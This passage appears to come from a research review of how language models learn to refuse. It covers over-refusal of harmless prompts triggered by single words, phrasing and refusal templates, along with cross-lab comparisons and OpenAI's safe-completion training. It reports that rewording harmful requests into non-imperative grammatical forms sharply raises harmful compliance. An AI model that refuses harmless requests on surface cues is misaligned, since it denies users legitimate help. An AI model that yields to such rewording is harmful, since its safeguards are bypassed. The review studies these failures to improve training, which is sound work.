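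Varying the apology helped less reliably. Gemma's false refusals on XSTest didn't change, and compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 1 to 6 percent in Gemma and from 1 to 10 percent in Mistral. If exact repetition were the whole problem, 15 different wordings should have helped more. Perhaps the models treat all 15 as versions of one reply.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The researchers made five versions of the rationale-only data. Each version added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 records whose request contained one of these words. They tested every model on 50 harmless questions for each word.

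In all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with statements attached to a word had the lowest or tied for the lowest compliance on harmless questions containing that word. Averaged over the four models, compliance fell by about 17 percentage points for the chosen word and about 6 points for the other four. Adding the statement to about 50 records was therefore enough to tie refusal partly to a single word. The smaller drop for the other words suggests that the statement also made the models more cautious in general. Some individual differences are only two or three questions, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any single result.

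Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why refusal statements increase false refusals. The experiments also tested base models without fine-tuning, using a few example refusals in the prompt. Llama falsely refused 48 percent of the safe XSTest prompts when the examples contained both a refusal statement and a rationale, and 19 percent when they contained only rationales. Since no fine-tuning had reinforced the refusal statement, the model must already have tended to copy it. Earlier experiments on base models also showed that starting a reply with an apology usually leads to a refusal. Fine-tuning on refusal statements probably strengthens a tendency that pretraining created.

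### Training on responses alone

Training a model without the harmful requests can show what they contribute. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) removed all requests from the training data, so the model saw only a marker for the assistant's turn, followed by a response. They combined 1,000 general responses with up to 500 refusals from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data, and trained comparison models on the same responses with their requests attached.

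The table gives the results with general responses from Alpaca. The first three columns are average refusal rates on four sets of unsafe requests.

| Model | Responses alone, no refusals | Responses alone, 500 refusals | With requests, 500 refusals | False refusal, responses alone | False refusal, with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
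| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% | 14% | 34% |

All four models refused more unsafe requests after training on refusals that no request accompanied. A rough way to see how this is possible is to write the odds of a refusal $r$ over a compliant answer $c$, given a request $x$, using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(r \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)} = \frac{p(r)}{p(c)} \times \frac{p(x \mid r)}{p(x \mid c)}$$

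Training on responses alone raises the first factor, how common refusals are overall. The second factor, how well the request fits a refusal compared with an answer, has to come from pretraining. Many refusals help because they mention the topic being declined, such as instructions for committing a crime or harming animals. The base model can match a new request to that topic without having seen such a request paired with a refusal. The formula shows how a model could refuse selectively after seeing only the responses, though language models don't literally compute these two factors.

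Most of the models still learned a lot from the requests. When the refusals were paired with requests, the refusal rate on unsafe requests was 29 points higher in Llama and 40 points higher in Mistral, but only 4 points higher in Gemma-2-9B. False refusals of safe requests also rose, by 10 points in Llama and 12 in Mistral. The pairs therefore taught Llama and Mistral to refuse more often, but somewhat selectively, since refusals of unsafe requests rose much more.

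The size of the gap also depends on the general data. When that data came from LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples, Llama refused 85 percent of unsafe requests after training on responses alone and 77 percent after training on requests and responses together. An and colleagues conclude that base models already have much of the ability to recognize unsafe requests. That seems right for Gemma-2-9B, but the other results show that a model may not use this ability reliably until it is trained on refusals paired with requests.

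### How the training method changes refusal

All the new fine-tuning described so far in this section was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares SFT with two alternatives on three base models. Plain SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe before each reply. The third method, ORPO, is a form of preference tuning.

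| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6% / 34.3% | 42.8% / 6.7% | 34.4% / 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0% / 31.0% | 0.8% / 7.9% | 31.6% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4% / 7.4% | 24.0% / 4.3% | 32.0% / 3.8% |

*The first figure in each cell is the false refusal rate on XSTest, and the second is harmful compliance on StrongREJECT.*

Plain SFT did worst on both measures in all three models. The researchers also computed a refusal direction for each version of each model and compared the angles between them. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the direction peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT.

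They also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of the network control refusal. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after SFT. After reasoning-augmented SFT, an MLP layer (which processes each token separately) had the largest effect. Qwen relied mainly on MLP layers after either kind of training, so this finding depends on the base model.

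Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, determines how a model computes refusal. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two. ORPO needs rejected replies, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, and its better scores could come partly from those prompts. They also counted false refusals by searching for stock phrases. If the search missed refusals worded differently, that might help explain why Gemma's false refusal rate was only 0.8 percent.

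Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as plain SFT but trains on replies that discuss the request before answering or declining. Its lower false refusal rates, and the clearest internal difference in the study, therefore come from the training data. These findings fit with Kim and Kim's results, because in both cases the better-performing replies address the particular request before, or instead of, giving a stock refusal.

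A list of the refusal datasets used to train a model can leave out how the replies were worded, which also affects how often the model refuses. With the same 256 harmful requests, Llama's false refusal rate ranged from 20 to 61 percent depending on the wording of the replies. Olmo 3 could therefore refuse quite differently from Tülu 3, even though the two share most of their safety requests.

Training data needs harmless examples even when its refusals are better worded. Training on even the best version of Kim and Kim's data, whose rationales name the requested action, left at least 17 percent of XSTest's safe prompts without a full answer. None of their 256 safety records was a contrast prompt.

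## Does the model learn to spot harm, or the wording of harmful requests?

The model learns some of both. Open models internally represent whether a request is harmful, and rewording the request seems to change that representation little. But their refusals also depend on grammar and single words, even when the meaning stays the same. The wording of the safety data can cause this dependence. In one experiment, training on more varied safety prompts removed most of it.

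### What surface matching would mean

Let $H$ stand for how harmful a request is and $F$ for its form, which includes its vocabulary, its grammar and the way it opens. For a model that responded only to harm, form would make no difference once harm was fixed:

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid H, F) = p(\text{refuse} \mid H)$$

Under the surface-matching hypothesis, a model's refusals depend partly on how a request is worded, because some wordings were paired with refusals in its safety training data. Researchers can check for this dependence by rewording requests without changing what they ask for. The cause is harder to establish, because a model could also have become sensitive to wording during pretraining. To test the cause, researchers have to change the safety data, retrain the model, and see whether its refusals change accordingly.

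A model can reasonably give some weight to wording, since the word "bomb" is more common in harmful requests and a short request may offer little else to go on. The problem arises when the model refuses because of the word even though the rest of the request makes clear that the meaning is harmless. If refusal rates stayed the same when requests were reworded, or if the model gave normal answers to ordinary requests phrased like harmful ones, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that it learned the wording rather than the harm.

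### Commands and questions in the training mixtures

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested how grammatical form affects models' responses to 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, all of which are commands (the imperative mood). The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each request in seven other grammatical forms, then gave every version to each of 16 open chat models ten times. They counted a request as answered if WildGuard judged at least one of the ten replies harmful.

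Every model answered more of the harmful requests in at least one other form than as commands, so a test made up only of commands would have missed the problem. The largest increase for each model ranged from 15 percentage points in Tülu 3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. Larger models weren't reliably better, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the bigger increase. These figures use the worst of seven forms and the worst of ten replies, so they apply to a user who keeps trying.

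To find out where the gap came from, the researchers classified the last sentence of each English prompt in three open post-training mixtures as a command or a question.

| Mixture | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | n/a |
| Tülu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

*Share of prompts that end in a command. Apertus has a single stage after SFT, listed here under preference tuning.*

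These shares describe whole mixtures, in which most prompts are unrelated to safety. Among the safety prompts alone, Klerings and colleagues found a more even split between commands and questions in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They argue that the commands in the rest of the data affect the model more than this balance does. But nearly all of those commands come with helpful answers, which should teach a model to answer commands rather than refuse them.

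Perhaps commands and questions are the wrong things to count. Half the examples in a safety dataset could be questions even if very few examples used less common phrasings. The study didn't measure how often those phrasings occur.

Nobody has traced the lean toward commands to a single public dataset. One candidate is the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs set, in which Bianchi and colleagues phrased every request as an instruction, but only part of that small set reached Tülu 3. WildJailbreak also has some repetition; in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found one grammatical pattern 87 times in a subset of it. They also found that a model refused harmful requests less often when they used a pattern from an unrelated kind of training data, which suggests that models associate grammatical patterns with particular tasks.

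### Retraining on varied safety prompts

The best evidence that the data matters is a retraining experiment in *Mood Matters*. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of Tülu 3's SFT mixture, after cutting the share of safety records to 1 percent. One copy of the model trained on no safety records, one on harmful requests phrased only as commands, and one on harmful requests in various grammatical forms.

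| Test | No safety records | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Harmful compliance, average of seven other forms | 70% | 47% | 10% |
| Harmful compliance, worst of seven other forms | 90% | 85% | 13% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.8 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 62.3 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 58.2 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

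*A request again counts as answered if at least one of ten replies was harmful.*

After safety training on commands only, the model refused every harmful command in the test, but it refused harmful requests much less often when their phrasing was missing from its safety data. Training on varied prompts cut harmful compliance from 85 to 8 percent for the type of phrasing where the model had done worst. On tests of general ability, its MMLU score fell by less than a point and its other scores rose slightly.

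However, compliance with harmful commands rose from 0 to 23 percent, so the worst rate across all eight forms fell from 85 to 23 percent rather than to 8. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety data now contained fewer commands, while commands in the rest of the mixture still came with helpful answers. The rise also rules out the explanation that varied prompts improved the results by making the model refuse more of everything.

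Since little else differed between the two runs, the wording of the safety prompts must have caused most of the change. But Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the training paraphrases and the test versions, using the same set of forms, so the model may have learned those forms and might still fail on others. The commands-only data is also more uniform than Tülu 3's real safety prompts. Uniform wording can produce the gap, but it may not have caused the gap in Tülu 3, whose 70B version had the smallest gap of the 16 models.

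This problem is at least partly separate from the fact that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A version of Gemma-2 9B that had learned to refuse even after starting a harmful reply still had a gap of 19 points, compared with 25 in the ordinary version. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the gap already existed after SFT. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then narrowed it for some forms and widened it for others.

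### Words that trigger false refusals

Grammar matters mostly when a model fails to refuse harmful requests. For false refusals, researchers more often suspect single words. *XSTest* is designed to isolate the effect of such words, with 25 safe prompts in each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. Small edits make most of these prompts unsafe, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model that refuses both versions has not acted on the words that make one safe and the other harmful.

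In 2023, Llama 2 70B with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38 percent of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 22 percent. It did worst on prompts whose context made clear they were safe, fully refusing 24 of 25. It mostly recognized the context but refused anyway, so misreading can't explain all of these refusals. Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused only 14 percent of the safe prompts, so its safety data can't have been the only cause. The XSTest team suspected that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in that data, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published it.

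VLGuard is a public safety dataset for models that take both images and text, so Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) could check in *Safety Mirage* whether a model trained on it learns to spot harm or just wording. Only the unsafe queries in VLGuard open with the word "Share". After training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.5 percent of safe queries as originally written and 91.8 percent once the researchers reworded them to open with "Share". Both rates were 0.4 percent before that training, so the training must have taught the model to associate "Share" with refusal.

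The same bias also worked in reverse. An opening common among VLGuard's safe queries led the model to answer unsafe queries it had refused. This is the clearest evidence here linking a surface cue to a specific public refusal dataset, though it comes from models that process images.

Text-only models can learn to refuse requests because of the harmless parts of harmful prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from a small set of harmful training prompts. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6 percent of these harmless versions before safety training and 71.4 percent afterwards. The rate fell as the wording moved further from the original, reaching 45.4 percent for the loosest versions. Those versions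 often kept the general topic, so the model may have been reacting to topics as well as wording.

The setup probably exaggerates the effect. Even with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca in its training data, the model refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems, far more than a normal assistant would. The comparison between kinds of harmless data is more useful. When Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the remnants, the model refused only 1 percent of the math problems. Its refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests fell from 96 to 56 percent, while its compliance with harmful requests on one test, SORRY-Bench, rose from 1.4 to 8 percent. Harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones less closely did less to prevent false refusals, which helps explain why contrast prompts work better than general instructions.

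*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a reason why refusals spread in this way. It tracked how strongly training Qwen2.5-1.5B on one prompt affected its behavior on another as the model learned to refuse. The effect stayed strong between toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic, so training the model to refuse a toxic prompt also made it more likely to refuse a harmless one that resembled it. The wording of the replies can add to the problem, since the fixed openings that Kim and Kim tested made models more sensitive to alarming words.

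### Ranking a vocabulary by its pull toward refusal

A November 2026 study measured this sensitivity word by word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ranked 71,583 words by how strongly each one pulls Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. They began with 24 pairs of a harmful and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of 96 prompts and recorded the model's activations just before its reply. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the difference between the harmful and the neutral version splits into four parts:

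$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word pair, and $I_{pw}$ is what remains. A word's score is how far it moves the model's activations along the direction of $\mu$, averaged over 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest. The researchers repeated the ranking for seven other models with up to 27 billion parameters. In all eight, words with higher scores raised refusals more on prompts not used in the scoring. Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused a set of harmless prompts, but adding one of ten top-scoring words to them raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word.

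An added word can change what a prompt seems to ask for, so that result isn't a clean test of surface matching. In nearly 99 percent of the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request. Replacing a word with a synonym is a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that most of the models refuse and swapped the highest-scoring word for a synonym with no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 5 points when they swapped an unimportant word. Language models, not people, judged whether the synonyms kept the meaning.

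Similar swaps in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points. For a quarter of those prompts, there was no synonym without a harmful association. In such cases, the word that triggers the refusal also makes the request harmful, and a model is right to respond to it.

The study doesn't show that safety training created any of these effects, as its researchers acknowledge. They suggest repeating the ranking at several points during safety training to see when the sensitivity appears. Sixty words ranked in the top 1 percent for all eight models, which could reflect shared safety data or just the contexts in which people use those words.

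### Do models still recognize harm when the wording changes?

A model might fail to refuse an unusually worded request because it doesn't recognize the harm. To check, Klerings and colleagues built a simple probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful commands and for harmless ones, giving two reference points. A new prompt with activations $h$ then gets the score

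$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

and the probe labels the prompt harmful if the average score over all layers is at least zero. It was right about 70 percent of the time on new commands, and about equally often on the seven forms it had never seen. Information about harm therefore survives changes in grammar that make refusals less reliable. An accuracy of 70 percent is modest when guessing would give 50, but JailbreakBench's harmless requests closely resemble its harmful ones.

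Other probes have scored much higher by relying on wording rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate public harmful datasets from general instructions or questions, and got accuracies above 98 percent. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the same task. The researchers then had GPT-4o remove the harm from the prompts but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful.

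Probes trained on a BeaverTails test set and Alpaca classified only 12 to 43 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests as harmful. One possible reason is that the BeaverTails prompts are mostly questions, while those in Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe could have separated the training data well just by telling questions from commands.

These are failures of the probes, and the models may still represent harm. But because a probe uses whatever separates two sets of text, the 70 percent from a closely matched comparison is more informative than 98 percent from an easy one.

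Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so those for harmless requests that the model refused were close to those for other harmless requests. At the end of the markers, they were close to those for harmful requests that the model refused. Comparing activations in this way gives weaker evidence than changing them.

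The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Shifting the activations along a "harmfulness direction", taken from the end of the request, changed the answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though that shift makes models refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request it internally represents as harmless. Llama 2 may have done this with the video-game questions.

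### How harm and form combine

Klerings and colleagues tested whether grammar itself influences refusal by searching inside Gemma-2 2B for features that respond to commands and also strengthen the refusal direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. When they amplified one such feature, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered. Amplifying random features had this effect only 18 percent of the time. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests it had previously answered.

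Suppressing the feature did much less, and the model gave harmful answers to only 8 of 100 harmful commands it had previously refused. Suppressing similar features reversed 3 percent of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and 23 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Commands alone don't trigger refusals, since three models refused at most 1 percent of 60 everyday commands.

A simple formula fits these results, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ as positive constants:

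$$\log \frac{p(\text{refuse})}{1 - p(\text{refuse})} = aH + bF - c$$

Here $F$ is high for forms that the model associates with refusal. An everyday command has a high $F$ but almost no $H$, so the total stays low and the model answers. A plainly harmful request usually has enough $H$ for the model to refuse it, whatever its form. Form matters most for requests in between, such as harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. The formula is only a sketch, and no one has fitted it to a model.

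The results for Gemma-2 2B allow a rough comparison between the effects of a request's harmfulness and its form. With one reply per request, the model refused 76 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the form, and 8 to 30 percent of the harmless ones. Within any single form, it refused harmful requests 66 to 82 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Changing the form at the same level of harm moved the refusal rate by at most 24 points.

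Harm therefore influenced this small model more than form did. But the effect of form grows when a user can try repeatedly. With ten replies per request, the largest gap between commands and another form rose from 24 points to 60.

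## Do models from different laboratories refuse alike, and are shared datasets the reason?

Leading models from different laboratories now refuse in a similar manner, though not in the same words, and they often differ in which borderline requests they refuse. Nobody has shown that public refusal datasets caused this similarity. The datasets have plausibly made some open models more alike, but similar company policies explain the resemblance among the leading closed models at least as well as the datasets do.

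### Similar manner, different words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted refusals by how they are worded. In May 2026, they sent 200 harmful prompts from two public collections to 16 models from six developers, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model. GPT-5.5 then labeled each response in up to three steps:

1. It recorded whether the model did what the user asked, fully, partly or not at all.
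2. If the model did not, it recorded the reason given. The options were no reason (a bare refusal), inability, the model's own rules, or ethics, which includes harm and illegality.
3. It also recorded 13 features of the wording, such as an apology, a condemnation of the request or an offer of other help.

GPT-5.5's labels for 100 responses matched human labels 95 percent of the time on the first step and 94 percent on the second.

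The models declined 77 percent of the time. They gave ethical reasons in 70 percent of these refusals and no reason in 23 percent. Three older models produced most of the bare refusals, those with no reason, and each had its own template. GPT-4o's template was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and 72 percent of its 144 bare refusals were identical. Llama 3.1 70B typically wrote "I can't assist with that request", and Llama 3.1 8B typically wrote "I can't fulfill that request".

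The refusal templates of GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ only in the apology, but this similarity is weak evidence of copying. GPT-4o apologized in 94 percent of its refusals and the Llama models in none, and copied refusals would probably have kept the apology. Such a short sentence could also easily arise independently in both models.

Refusals from newer models usually include an explanation, vary more in wording, and rarely include an apology. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 included an apology in more than 90 percent of refusals, compared with 0 to 4 percent for those from early 2026.

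As a rough measure of how alike two models are, the table gives the average difference between their rates for the 13 features, using the rates Li and colleagues published.

| Models compared | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 9 |
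| GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o | 25 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 |

By this measure, GPT-5.3 refuses more like Claude Opus 4.6 than like its predecessor GPT-4o. The gap between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Sonnet models shrank from 28 points to 8 as both companies settled on firm refusals that include an explanation of what is wrong with the request and an offer of something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the exception. It mentions being an AI in 68 percent of its refusals, which GPT-5.3 almost never does.

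The features are broad, so two refusals can share all of them but have hardly any words in common. The models also refused somewhat different prompts, which could account for a few points of difference.

Models resemble each other in ordinary writing too, where refusal data should matter little. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer open-ended requests 50 times each. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same prompt look alike even when their ideas differ. It found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it only two to three times as often.

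Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, concluded that 18 current models "say similar things in different words". Between 2024 and 2026, the models became more consistent with themselves but not more like one another. Of the 21 significant changes in measures of distance between models, 14 were increases. The convergence in refusals therefore isn't simply part of a general convergence in how models write.

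### How much do their refusals overlap?

Zhang and colleagues compared which of the roughly 1,100 harmless prompts in FalseReject's test set each of seven models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 percent of those that Claude refused.

These figures sound high, but a model that refused every prompt would overlap completely with any other model. If two models refused prompts independently of each other, the share of A's refusals that B also refused would simply be B's overall refusal rate. A fairer measure divides the observed overlap by that rate:

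$$\text{ratio to chance} = \frac{P(B \text{ refuses} \mid A \text{ refuses})}{P(B \text{ refuses})}$$

Both overlaps are based on the same shared refusals, so Claude must have refused about 87% as many prompts as GPT-4.5 (0.67 / 0.77). GPT-4.5 refused more than half of the test set. The table shows the correction for three possible refusal rates. Agreement beyond chance is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that refuse exactly the same prompts.

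| GPT-4.5's refusal rate (assumed) | Claude's rate, and the overlap expected by chance | Observed overlap | Ratio to chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 67% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 52% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 61% | 67% | 1.1 | 0.19 |

So the overlap was at most about one and a half times what chance would produce. If GPT-4.5 refused 77 percent of the prompts, chance would account for all of the overlap.

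Even an overlap well above chance wouldn't be evidence of shared data, because unrelated models can both refuse the more alarming prompts more often. Suppose two such models each refuse 90 percent of the most alarming half of a test set and 10 percent of the rest. Each refuses half of the prompts overall, so the overlap expected by chance is 50 percent, but 82 percent of one model's refusals are also the other's.

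The choice of prompts also matters, because the test set includes only those that at least one of four open models refused. Adding prompts that no model refuses would lower both models' refusal rates without changing the 67 percent, so the same overlap would look more impressive.

Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 had overlaps of more than 80 percent with other models, which suggests that they mostly refused prompts that other models refuse too. But total refusals varied widely. Mistral 7B refused 18 percent of the test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 84 percent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) still found a large spread, with models from three laboratories refusing 15 to 45 percent of FalseReject prompts. Two Anthropic models nearly spanned that range, so models from the same laboratory evidently don't always refuse at similar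 rates.

### What could make refusals alike?

If shared datasets make models refuse alike, models trained on the same dataset should agree more than other models do, especially on the topics it covers. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this. They fine-tuned five base models from Alibaba, Meta and Google on the same sample of Tülu 3 data, which includes refusals. The five models then gave acceptable answers to 92 to 99 percent of StrongREJECT's harmful prompts. When fine-tuned on OpenThoughts reasoning data instead, the same base models scored 38 to 82 percent. Training on the same data can therefore give models with different pretraining similar refusal rates. However, scores close to 100 percent leave little room for differences, and two models can refuse equally often without refusing the same requests.

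The Allen Institute kept the requests in its safety data from one model to the next but replaced many of the replies. Models that share data in this way should be more alike in what they refuse than in how they refuse it. The leading closed models show nearly the opposite pattern. They refuse in a similar manner but differ widely over borderline requests. This suggests that public datasets are not the main reason for their resemblance, though nobody can rule out a contribution without seeing their training data.

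Distillation, meaning training one model on another's responses, should make a student model refuse like its teacher and like the teacher's other students. The students' wording could be similar even when their requests come from different datasets. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested two models distilled from DeepSeek R1 by supplying the first sentence of their reasoning. The same sentences led to broadly similar refusal outcomes in both. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that both models inherited this link between first sentence and refusal from R1.

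A student model might even acquire its teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm from data that contains no refusals. *Imprinting* (2026) tests this with three teachers, one trained to avoid harm and another to accept it. All three answer the same science and mathematics questions, and a separate student trains on each teacher's correct answers. The paper concludes that distillation can shift a student's behavior. If tendencies toward harm spread this way, a record of the refusal datasets used to train a model would omit some of what influenced its refusals.

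It is harder to tell how far distillation has made commercial models alike. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reported high degrees of distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. But one of its two measures was the similarity of the models' responses, so using that measure to explain similarity would be circular. Developers may also combine several teacher models, which should dilute the style of any one of them. NVIDIA, for example, used five open models to write responses for Nemotron 3 Nano.

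If several laboratories trained their models to satisfy the same refusal classifier, the models should share its mistakes. There is no public evidence that leading laboratories do this, but researchers do use shared classifiers to measure refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used WildGuard after finding that it agreed with people on 96.3 percent of replies to XSTest prompts. Some of the disputed replies that WildGuard labeled as refusals only asked for clarification or corrected a false premise. When a study uses one classifier for every model, such errors can make the models look more alike than they are.

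A company's classifiers can also make its models refuse differently from one another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that Claude 4 Opus refused biology requests much more often than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because Anthropic had deployed a classifier with Opus to block dangerous ones.

Usage policies can produce fixed wording without any dataset. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a guideline, evidently OpenAI's, that a refusal should normally be one sentence with a brief apology and statement of inability. The guideline gives "I can't help with that" as an example and rules out preaching. When asked to write a phishing message, GPT-4.1 replied almost exactly as the guideline prescribes, while Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 explained what was wrong with the request. GPT-4o's template could have come from a rule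 like this.

If policies also determined which requests models refuse, models under the same policy should agree closely. In the *Stress-Testing* study, five OpenAI models covered by one published specification strongly disagreed on more than 26,000 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to set one value against another, so the count is weak evidence about everyday requests, but it does show that a written policy leaves many cases open. In one case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification favors presenting any side of a debate. Their agreement must have come from something other than the written policy, such as shared training data or a shared view of the harm.

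If models refuse alike because they agree about what is harmful, they should overlap most on plainly harmful requests and least on disputed ones. The results of Li and colleagues fit this well. Every model refused at least 85 percent of the requests about violent crime. For defamation, the rate ranged from 17 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 percent in Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning mode, though each category had only about a dozen prompts. A common view of harm needn't come from refusal data, since base models already separate many harmful requests from harmless ones.

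This explanation works less well for FalseReject, where every refusal is a mistake by the standard of the people who checked the prompts. Two models that wrongly refuse the same harmless request share an error, which is better evidence of a common source than a shared refusal to help with murder. But people also disagree about which prompts are harmful. The WildGuard annotators' agreement of 0.55 was only slightly above the highest figure calculated earlier for GPT-4.5 and Claude. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that overlap of this size can occur without shared training data.

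### OpenAI's change to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a move away from hard refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on the intent a prompt seems to express. They gave OpenAI's o3 two wordings of the same technical question about igniting a firework compound. It answered one in full but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

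Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the apparent intent. During supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model reads the relevant safety policy along with a prompt, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI removes the policy text from the training example, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The examples teach three kinds of response:

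- a full answer, when the request is harmless;
- a general answer without operational detail, when the topic is restricted but not forbidden;
- a refusal with a short reason and an alternative, when even a general answer would be unsafe.

Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

$$r = h \times s$$

In an example with invented scores, a dangerous answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) receives 0, a bare refusal ($h = 0.1$, $s = 1$) receives 0.1, and a safe general explanation ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$) receives 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason or a useful alternative, so a stock sentence is rarely the best reply even when the model has to decline.

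OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The old rule required models to refuse prompts that resembled a request for advice or instructions. Under the new rule, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. It should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe as the other version on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arises because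 the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest score.

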